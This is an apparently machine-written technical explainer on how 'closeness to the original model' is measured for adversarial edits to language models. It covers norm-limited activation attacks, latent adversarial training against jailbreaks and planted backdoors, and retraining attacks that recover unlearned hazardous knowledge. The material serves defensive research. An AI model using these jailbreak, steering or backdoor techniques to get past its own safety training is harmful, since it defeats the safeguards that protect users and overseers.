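# Trust regions and fluency constraints for adversarial edits to language-model outputs

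## What is being edited, and what does it mean to stay close to the original model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. An adversarial edit is a deliberate change that makes the model's output serve an adversary's aim. It can alter the prompt, the model's internal calculations, its output probabilities, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the finished text. Researchers often require the edited system to stay close to the reference model, which is the model before any edits. This limit lets them compare attacks, and it serves as a proxy for something the adversary may care about, such as readable text or a change that nobody notices. How good a proxy it is depends on how researchers define "close", and they define it in several different ways.

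### From scores to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get logits for the next position.

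The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product with one factor per token. Its logarithm is a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the toy probabilities were the same at every position (in a real model they shift with every token), the text A A C would have a log-probability of −0.408 − 0.408 − 2.408, or about −3.22. The single C lowers the total about as much as six A's would.

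Scoring one text this way takes little compute, but writing down the whole distribution is infeasible. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts of ten tokens. Researchers instead estimate distances between output distributions from samples, or compute them one token position at a time.

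### Where an edit can enter

| Place | What changes | Access the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that goes into the model | Permission to send input |
| Embeddings and activations | The vectors that stand for each token at the model's entrance, and the vectors that later layers compute from them | A running copy whose intermediate values the adversary can alter |
| Logits | The scores before softmax | Control of the step that picks tokens |
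| Weights | The model's parameters | The parameters themselves, and computing power for any retraining |
| Finished text | Words, after generation has ended | The text alone |

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, sort interventions similarly, into input, internal and output levels. They study defences, but an attacker has the same entry points. Prompting works through an ordinary commercial interface, while changing activations, weights or logits, they say, requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. They leave out fine-tuning because it needs gradients and training hardware, but an adversary with the weights has no reason to rule it out.

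The need for access also affects which models researchers test. Only around half of the methods in the 27 papers that Si and colleagues surveyed had results on models of 12 billion parameters or more. Most measurements in research on adversarial edits also come from small open-weight models, so they may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

### Close input or close output

"Close to the original" can refer to the distance between the edited and original prompts or between the edited and original output distributions. Papers often use the same terms for both, but neither kind of closeness implies the other.

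*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that labeled a one-line film review negative, then labeled it positive when "film" became "films". By contrast, a thorough paraphrase can change nearly every word of a prompt and hardly affect the answer.

The same amount of editing can also shift a model's output more for some inputs than for others. *SALMAN* (2025) describes an experiment that applied deletions, insertions and swaps to two groups of texts, keeping the edit distance (the number of character changes) equal between them. The output distribution shifted more in the group that the method had flagged as fragile. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's sensitivity at an input as the average divergence between its output distribution there and its output distributions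 at variants within a set input distance.

The two kinds of closeness conflict in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model's safety training would otherwise block. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) requires the attacking prompt to resemble ordinary text. It does not require the output to stay near the reference model's, and it could not, because the attack succeeds only by turning a refusal into an answer.

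### Two origins of the limits

The phrase "trust region" comes from numerical optimisation. *The Ball-Proximal (="Broximal") Point Method* (2025) traces the idea to Levenberg's 1944 work on least-squares problems and its wide adoption to Marquardt's 1963 work. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (Rieussec and Bastin, 2026) describes the standard loop. To minimise a complicated function, the algorithm builds a simple approximation of it around the current point, usually a quadratic one. It then looks for a good step inside a ball whose radius marks how far the approximation is trusted to hold, and divides the actual decrease in the function by the predicted decrease. If the prediction was 10 and the function fell by 9, the ratio is 0.9, so the algorithm takes the step and may widen the ball. If the function fell by only 0.5, the approximation was poor at that range,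 so the algorithm shrinks the ball.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. TRPO improves a policy by maximising an estimate of its reward. The estimate assumes that the new policy leads to the same situations as the old one, which is nearly true only when the change is small. (In text, changing one early token changes the context of every token after it.) TRPO therefore caps the distance between the old and new action probabilities at each update.

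The cap makes a large difference in training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared several such limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than random, while every limited version scored between 0.62 and 0.82.

The other origin is image recognition, where the limit stood for what people can see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned from the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a smaller change. In their best-known example, they changed each input value by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit on the network's input scale. The classifier's output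 changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. They explained that many small changes add up. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the most damaging direction, and the weights have average magnitude m, a linear unit's activation moves by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even when the cap ε stays the same.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalized this approach. They fix a set of allowed perturbations around each image, typically a norm ball (all changes smaller than a given radius under some measure of length), and let the adversary search it for the most damaging one. Their search method, projected gradient descent, takes steps that increase the classifier's error and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves.

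The radius serves different purposes in optimisation and in work on adversarial images. In optimisation, it limits the error from using a local approximation. The region is re-centred after every step, so a policy can take many small steps and finish far from where it started. The norm ball around an image stays centred on the original because it measures how far the result differs from that image. Work on adversarial edits also needs a fixed centre, so a trust region there is the set of edits within a stated distance of the reference model. Limiting the size of each step is not enough to define that set.

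Even for images, the norm was a convenience. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) adopts it because "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define, and concedes that such norms measure perceptual similarity badly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that many real attackers don't need their changes to be invisible. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter and preserve the content, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping.

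### Why text has no invisible change

Pixel values are almost continuous, so an image can nearly always be changed too slightly for anyone to see. Text is made of discrete tokens, and Morris and colleagues note that two different sequences are never entirely indistinguishable. Lookalike characters come closest to an exception, but any program that reads the character codes can tell them apart. Instead of a single radius, Morris and colleagues propose four constraints on the edited text: it should keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, overlap with the original in its characters, and arouse no suspicion. An edit can satisfy one constraint while violating another. For example, changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet replaces only a few letters but alters the meaning. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's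 homework may stand out in an academic paper.

Embeddings are continuous, so a norm ball can again bound the edit, but the edited embedding may not correspond to any text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The closest pair was 0.030 apart, 30 times the perturbation radius of 0.001 used in the analysis, so a change within that radius never reaches another token and nobody could type it. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), a search for the token nearest each perturbed embedding returned the original token every time, although the internal representations had moved substantially. People don't see such changes because they don't read embeddings, but a small perturbation can still change the output considerably.

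A model that samples its tokens writes a different text on each run, so there is usually no single original output to compare with the edited one. That leaves two workable measures: the distance between the edited and reference distributions, and the probability of a given text under some language model.

### Three measures, worked in numbers

Take the three-token vocabulary again and let an edit add 2 to the logit of C. The logits become 2, 1 and 2.

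| Token | Reference probability | Edited probability | ln(edited / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.422 | −0.454 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.155 | −0.454 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.422 | 1.546 |

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of the log-ratio ln(P/Q), with P supplying the weights of the average:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

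Putting the edited distribution first gives 0.422 × (−0.454) + 0.155 × (−0.454) + 0.422 × 1.546 = 0.390 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, while putting the reference first gives 0.274. The difference can be much larger. If an edit instead forbids C and shares its probability between A and B in proportion to their existing probabilities, the divergence is 0.094 nats with the edited distribution first but infinite with the reference first, because the reference model sometimes produces C and the edited model never does.

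Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Schulman and colleagues compute it as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is equivalent. When the edit adds 2 to C's logit, total variation is 0.332, which is the increase in the probability that the next token is C. Total variation is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

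The perplexity of a text under a scoring model is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Under the fixed reference probabilities, A A C has an average of 3.22 / 3 = 1.074 and a perplexity of 2.93, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. A A A has a perplexity of 1.50. Perplexity does not measure the distance between models. An edited model that writes only A would always produce text with a perplexity of 1.50, but it would be 0.408 nats from the reference, further than the edit that boosted C.

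### Hard limits, penalties and trade-off curves

There are two common ways to build a distance into an attack. A hard limit tells the optimiser to maximise attack strength subject to distance ≤ δ. A penalty tells it to maximise attack strength − β × distance, where the weight β sets the price of moving away. Suppose the adversary simply wants C, so that attack strength is the probability of C:

| Added to C's logit | Probability of C | KL(edited ‖ reference), nats |
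|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.996 |

A hard limit of δ = 0.390 selects the row that adds 2. So does a penalty with β = 0.5, because the best addition in this example is 1/β. The two methods give different results when the starting point changes. If C begins at a probability of 0.001, the penalty still adds 2, which raises C only to 0.007 at a distance of 0.008, while the same hard limit lets the adversary raise C to about 0.1. A fixed δ limits the distance but lets the trade-off between distance and the adversary's gain vary, whereas a fixed β sets that trade-off and lets the distance vary.

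Policy training faced this problem early. The theory behind TRPO recommends a penalty with weight 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest gain or loss that any single action can bring and γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 the weight is 39,600 times ε, which makes the policy updates tiny, so Schulman and colleagues switched to a hard limit. In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues added that no single penalty weight β works well across problems, or even throughout one training run. They tested a rule that doubles β when the measured divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves it when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5.

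A hard limit can also allow large changes in individual situations if it applies only to the average. In practice, TRPO caps the average divergence over situations because a separate cap on each would be unmanageable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this does not enforce the cap on maximum divergence that the theory calls for. An adversary can exploit this, since an average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts allows 10 nats on one prompt if there is no divergence on the rest.

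Varying δ or β and plotting attack strength against distance gives a trade-off curve. The last table shows four points on one such curve. A published success rate is usually a single point, and one attack may look stronger than another only because it moved further from the reference. To compare two attacks fairly, a researcher has to read both curves at the same distance and check that both papers computed that distance in the same direction, since the edit that measures 0.390 nats in one direction measures 0.274 in the other.

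## How does a norm limit on internal edits work, and what does training within it protect against?

A norm limit caps the length of the vector that an edit adds to a model's embeddings, activations or logits. An attacker searches for the most damaging vector within the limit. A defender can run the same search and then train the model to behave well even when that vector is added. Researchers call this latent adversarial training, where "latent" refers to the model's internal activations rather than its input text.

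### The search, step by step

In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. An attacker with a copy of the model can add a vector δ of their own, and projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used on images, is the usual way to choose it:

1. Start with δ = 0, which leaves the model unedited.
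2. Run the model with δ added and compute the adversarial objective, for example the log-probability of a harmful answer.
3. Compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to δ raises the objective fastest, and take a step that way.
4. Measure the length of δ. If it exceeds the limit ε, multiply δ by ε divided by its length.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

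Step 4 is the projection. Suppose the limit is 6 and a step has taken δ to (6, 6, 3), using three coordinates here instead of the thousands in a real activation. Its Euclidean length is √(36 + 36 + 9) = 9, so δ is outside the ball. Multiplying every coordinate by 6/9 gives (4, 4, 2), whose length is 6. If the next step adds (2, −1, 2), δ becomes (6, 3, 4), with a length of 7.81, and the projection brings it back to (4.61, 2.30, 3.07). The length is 6 again, but the direction has changed. Once δ has reached the edge of the ball, the search makes progress mostly by changing its direction.

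The search follows the local slope for a fixed number of steps, so it finds a damaging vector but not necessarily the worst one, and it may not reach the edge of the allowed region. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared several defences against jailbreaks. For latent adversarial training, they used a radius of 6.0, 16 steps and a step size of 0.001. If each step is the gradient times the step size, the gradient must average at least 375 in length for δ to get from zero to the edge, though an optimiser that rescales the gradient would change that figure. When the steps are too short to reach the edge, the number of steps limits the search, and a larger radius would change nothing.

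### What a radius of 6 covers

How tight a given norm limit is depends largely on where in the network the vector is added. An early change passes through more layers, which may amplify it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. When they moved the attack to an earlier layer, they had to lower the limit, because otherwise the model failed to forget. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) settled on a fairly early layer for transformers, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from attacking four evenly spaced layers than from attacking one.

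Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, because their search and their model train on different answers to the same prompt. The limit may apply to the whole prompt or to each token. If a 100-token prompt has a single limit of 6, a perturbation spread evenly can have a length of only 0.6 at each token (6 divided by the square root of 100). If each token has its own limit of 6, the combined length can reach 60.

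The same arithmetic applies to layers. Four layers with a separate limit of 6 each allow a combined length of 12, whereas a shared limit of 6 leaves 3 per layer if the search splits it evenly. Separate limits are even looser if the four vectors point the same way, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. Four vectors of length 6 could then add up to a shift of 24 by the last of the four points, provided the layers in between did not change them.

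The effect of an absolute limit also depends on the length of the activation. A vector of length 6 changes an activation of length 60 by 10%, but one of length 600 by only 1%. A relative limit, stated as a fraction of the original length, avoids this problem. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a relative limit for images of handwritten digits. The images have a typical length of about 9.2, so a relative limit of 0.15 equals an absolute radius of about 1.4. Work on language models tends to give absolute radii.

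Two sets of values published in 2026 show how hard norm limits are to compare. One comes from Assogba and colleagues, and the other from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, in which Duddu and He (2026) trained models to answer questions about private documents without revealing sensitive details.

| | Assogba and colleagues | Duddu and He |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 6.0 | 2.0 |
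| Where the vectors go in | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | Four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth |
| Search steps | 16 | 8 |
| Models | Four, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters | Three, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters |

A radius of 6.0 is three times as permissive as 2.0 only if the activations have similar lengths and the vectors are added at similar places. Both papers include a version of Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model with 42 layers. Assogba and colleagues' last attack point in that model is layer 24, a little over halfway up, while Duddu and He's is layer 38. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the radius by trial, searching over values in every experiment.

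### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Even within one model and one layer, two edit vectors of the same length can have very different effects. The three-token vocabulary used earlier gives an extreme example. Adding 1.155 to all three logits is an edit of length 2, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 2 to C's logit alone is an edit of the same length, and it raises C's probability from 0.090 to 0.422. We can therefore derive a limit on KL divergence from a norm limit only if we also know how strongly the output responds to edits in each direction.

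A norm limit on hidden-layer edits has a related problem, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A vector of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first, well within normal variation, but ten standard deviations along the second. One remedy is to whiten the space by dividing each direction by its standard deviation, apply the limit there, and convert the result back. In the original space, the allowed edits then form an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and it is longer in directions where activations vary more.

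Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening while training Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. They measured remaining knowledge with a familiarity score, based on how often the model's completions showed knowledge of the books. With an ordinary ball, latent perturbations cut familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039 on prompts that included a summary of the series, and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 45.6% to 43.9%. In the whitened runs, which also updated fewer parameters, familiarity fell only from 0.130 to 0.119, while MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 43.2% to 44.0%. The whitened runs therefore preserved general ability better but lost most of the extra forgetting. Casper and colleagues tried a similar normalisation and found no clear difference. These results don't clearly show that reshaping the ball improves training.

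How far a model's activations move partly predicts how its behaviour changes. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) took 100 requests with ten paraphrases each and measured how far each paraphrase moved the activations halfway through Llama-2-13B's layers. For the paraphrase of each request that produced the worst answer, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality. Larger shifts tended to go with worse answers, but many requests didn't fit the pattern. Since all the paraphrases kept the meaning of the original request, the distance doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed.

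### Points that no text can reach

An embedding inside the ball may not correspond to any text, as the BERT-tiny example showed, and the same is true of activations in deeper layers. Casper and colleagues note that a layer's possible inputs do not generally map onto its whole output space, so real text cannot produce every internal state.

A vector of this kind is useless by itself to an attacker who can only send prompts, but it can help a defender. Finding a prompt that triggers a hidden failure may take an enormous search over text, whereas a continuous search can push the activations directly towards the state that produces the failure. Casper and colleagues rely on this when they train on latent attacks without knowing which inputs would trigger the failure.

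However, the search may be wasted on internal states unrelated to real use. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch. This removes extreme values, but values that are individually normal can still form a combination that no text produces.

### Training against the worst vector in the ball

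Latent adversarial training puts the search inside a training loop. Write f for the layers below the point of attack and g for the layers above it, so that an unedited model computes g(f(x)) from a prompt x. If y is the desired answer, L is the training loss (low when the desired answer is likely) and θ stands for the model's weights, the training problem is:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

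The inner maximum is the bounded attack, in which projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging δ for each training example while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the defence, in which the program holds δ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite δ. The program then draws new examples and searches again, because the old δs may no longer work on the updated model.

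The norm limit restricts only δ. Nothing in the formula keeps the trained weights near those of the reference model, so a model that learns to refuse every request could score well. Preserving ordinary behaviour requires a separate term.

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted search, which tries to make the model do badly at its task in any way it can. Sheshadri and colleagues made the search targeted, so that it steers towards a particular bad behaviour. For jailbreaks, each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, and the losses are:

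- **Attack:** −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal)), with δ added. The search minimises this.
- **Defence:** −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer)), with the same δ added. The weight update minimises this.
- **Ordinary behaviour:** a loss on harmless requests, with no δ. It either rewards good sample answers or penalises the KL divergence from the reference model's output distribution to the trained model's.

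The second part of the defence loss is largest when the attack makes the harmful answer most likely. It contributes 4.6 when that answer has a probability of 0.99 under the attack, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and only 0.01 when it is 0.01. Duddu and He use a similar term but ignore tokens whose probability is already below about 0.7%, so that training doesn't keep pushing it lower.

For the harmless requests, Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from the KL penalty than from sample answers. They suggest that sample answers can limit a capable model if they are worse than what it would have written. Duddu and He also use a KL penalty, but put the trained model's distribution first in the formula, so penalties from the two papers are not directly comparable.

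### The 2024 experiments

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent attacks could fix problems that developers had not found. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained the models further on clean data with perturbed inputs, adversarial latent vectors, or random latent vectors of the same length. They repeated each method with several radii and compared the trade-off curves between accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack.

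On an image classifier, latent training produced every point on the best curve. Against 18 kinds of attack that the training had not used, it improved the area under the curve by 68% more than training on perturbed inputs did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. On a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1% for both unseen attacks and backdoors, and training with random vectors or perturbed embeddings sometimes did better.

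With some settings, both latent training and training on perturbed inputs made a language model *more* responsive to its backdoor, without using any examples that contained the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their targeted version on three problems. To test resistance to jailbreaks, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training under attacks on both the embeddings and four hidden layers. The results for Llama-3-8B, in percent, were:

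| Test | Reference model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: another model keeps rewriting the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack success: the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Attack success: gradient-guided search for a suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack success: many examples of compliance, plus a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
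| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

None of these attacks adds a latent vector, so the training protected against kinds of attack it did not include. It is less certain how much of that protection comes from attacking the hidden layers, because the Llama-3 comparison has no version trained with embedding attacks alone. Targeting the search did help, since the untargeted version was much weaker against suffixes and prewritten openings.

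Success rates also depend heavily on the grader. The table uses StrongREJECT, an automatic grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a different grader, the success rate against the reference model rose from 8.9% to 54.0% for rewritten requests and from 19.7% to 59.6% for suffixes. The ranking of the defences stayed broadly similar, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single rate.

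Latent vectors also took little computation to find. On Llama-2-7B, an earlier method that searched for adversarial text during training used 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while the latent version used 9 times as much.

The clearest result was on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models in which a secret phrase triggered harmful answers, and trained them to prefer harmless ones without using the phrase in training. A reward model then scored the answers for safety. In one of the five, the score with the phrase present was −12.9 at the start and −8.7 after ordinary preference training, but 2.7 when the training included latent attacks. Training with latent attacks worked on all five models and, when it used standard prompts, lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

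This seems to conflict with Casper and colleagues' warning about strengthened backdoors. The difference may be whether the search was targeted. Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the backdoor did, though not its trigger phrase, and they aimed the vectors at that behaviour. An untargeted search isn't particularly likely to find it.

### Later variants and uses

Several papers since then have changed the limit or the search. Fu and Barez, who wanted models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question, limit the change in the model's loss instead of the length of δ. They look for the longest δ that changes the loss on the correct answer by no more than a small margin. Rescaling δ cannot enforce this limit, because the loss has no simple relation to δ's length, so they add a penalty whose weight rises whenever δ breaks the limit.

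Loosening the margin from 0.01 to 0.10 hardly changed the length that δ reached. That length kept growing during the search at every setting, which suggests that activations can move a long way in some directions with little effect on the loss. The practical gains were small. On the worst of each question's paraphrases, Llama-3-8B beat a GPT-4 baseline 1.99% of the time after this training, compared with 1.44% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.04% after standard latent adversarial training. With only 100 questions, those differences are too small to rank the methods.

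*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains against random vectors of a fixed size, in layers chosen for their vulnerability, instead of searching for the most damaging vectors. It finally blends the trained weights with the original ones to limit the loss of general ability. Random vectors take less compute than a search, but a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to be close to the most damaging one.

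*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) extends the technique to personality statements. The vectors push the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to disagree. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes training more efficient by updating far fewer parameters. Nearly all the measurements come from small open-weight models. Sheshadri and colleagues used no model above 10 billion parameters, although Duddu and He cite a study that went up to 70 billion.

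### Attacks outside the ball

Even inside the ball, this training gives no guarantee, because it covers only the vectors that the search found. Beyond the ball, its protection depends on the vector's direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever a weighted sum of its activations is above some threshold, and training leaves every harmful request at a distance of 6.5 from that threshold. No vector of length 6 can cross it. A vector of length 7 can if it points straight at the threshold, but one that points 60 degrees away needs a length of more than 13, because only half its length is in the right direction. The protection therefore extends past the radius in most directions, but in the worst direction it ends just outside it.

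Real networks are not this simple, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how quickly protection fades with longer vectors; they tested prompts and retraining instead. An attacker who can edit activations can use a longer vector or a different layer. Casper and colleagues train on latent attacks to prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs, not to defend it against such an attacker.

A jailbreak prompt replaces or adds tokens, so it can move the activations at every layer by any amount. The min-max formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained within a radius of 6 will resist one. That has to be tested, and the results are mixed. The Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained resisted most automated attacks, but they still found ordinary conversational prompts that got past it.

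Duddu and He found that latent training can make some leaks more common. They tested three kinds of question about private documents: ordinary ones, adversarial ones designed to force a leak, and indirect ones that asked the model to describe or spell out the sensitive details. In their document-search task, latent training cut Gemma 2 9B's word-for-word leaks under adversarial questions from 99% to 23%, but raised them under indirect questions from 61% to 89%. The other two models leaked less after training under both kinds of question. The improvements were measured against a fairly modest attack, since one of the two automated methods tried only three to five strategies from a fixed list. Duddu and He rely on a second model to check each answer, which reduced leaks to 5% or less.

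Retraining is further outside the ball because it changes the weights. After training a model to forget hazardous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes it for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten material. For one of the methods, unlearning with latent attacks lowered accuracy on the biology test from 62.5% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the brief retraining raised it to 55.4%. Including latent attacks in the unlearning made the knowledge harder to recover but left most of it in the model. On average, retraining recovered 59.9% of the lost performance when the unlearning had included latent attacks, and 74.7% when it had not.

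### The cost in ordinary ability

Assogba and colleagues' comparison shows how much the cost can vary. They used one radius and one set of layers for four models and tested each against 12 kinds of jailbreak. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and another language model graded fluency. Each cell gives the score before and after latent adversarial training:

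| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |

With the same nominal radius, instruction-following fell by 3.7 points on Qwen and 67.1 on Llama. Better defenses don't fully explain the largest safety gains, because an incoherent answer can't help anyone do harm and so counts as safe. Llama's fluency score of 31.6 suggests that some of its near-perfect safety comes from incoherent text. Both Gemma models lost less than two points on MMLU, so testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

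These figures probably overstate how much performance a carefully tuned version would lose. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the radius by trial and used a KL penalty on harmless requests. Their Llama-3-8B lost 2.5 points on MMLU, about one point out of 100 on a test of conversation, and almost none of its willingness to answer harmless requests. The objective Assogba and colleagues write out has no separate term for harmless requests, which may explain part of the gap. Differences in activation length may also contribute, but the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

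Averages over several benchmarks can also mislead. Fu and Barez reported that standard latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3-8B's average over six tests from 59.9 to 57.0. The whole drop came from one set of easy science questions, where accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.8%. On the other five tests, the average was 55.8 with or without the latent attacks. Latent training made Duddu and He's models worse at the task itself. In the first of their three applications, answering questions about a single document, it reduced the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones by 2 to 7 points out of 100, and all three models became slightly more likely to leak sensitive details in reply to ordinary questions.

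## How does a limit on the output distribution work?

A distributional limit caps or penalises the change in the model's output distribution, usually measured as the KL divergence between the edited and reference distributions. It works the same way for a prompt, an activation vector or a weight change, because the model produces a next-token distribution in every case.

### The best edit under a penalty

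Suppose an adversary gives every possible text y a reward R(y), which is high when the text serves the adversary's aim. The adversary wants the distribution q that maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution p:

Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q ‖ p)

Writing R(y) as β ln exp(R(y)/β) brings both parts under one logarithm:

β Σ q(y) ln [ p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / q(y) ]

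Let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all texts, and define q\*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z. The objective equals β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*). Only the second term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best edit is q\*. This is the reference distribution with each text's probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

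Texts that give the adversary the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. A text with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the edited model, however high its reward.

In this example, one token has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, every other token has a reward of 0, and β = 0.2. The formula multiplies the token's probability by e⁵, or 148.4, which is the same as adding 1/β = 5 to its logit. The token's weight becomes 0.148, and the other tokens keep their total weight of 0.999. Dividing by the sum, 1.147, gives the token a probability of 0.129. The KL divergence from the reference distribution is 0.129 × 5 − ln 1.147 = 0.51 nats. The best addition to C's logit in the earlier example with tokens A, B and C was 1/β for the same reason.

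Real edits usually fall short of q\*. For example, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies steering vectors added to the last activation before the logits. Such a vector has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot produce most reweightings. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on what an edit can gain at a given β.

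### Which distribution comes first

The objective above puts the edited distribution first, which is often called reverse KL, while forward KL puts the reference first. Each order gives the most weight to tokens that its first distribution favours. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, for four edits that each change one token's probability and keep the relative probabilities of the others.

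| Change in the token's probability | Edited first | Reference first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 → 0.5 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 → 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 → 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

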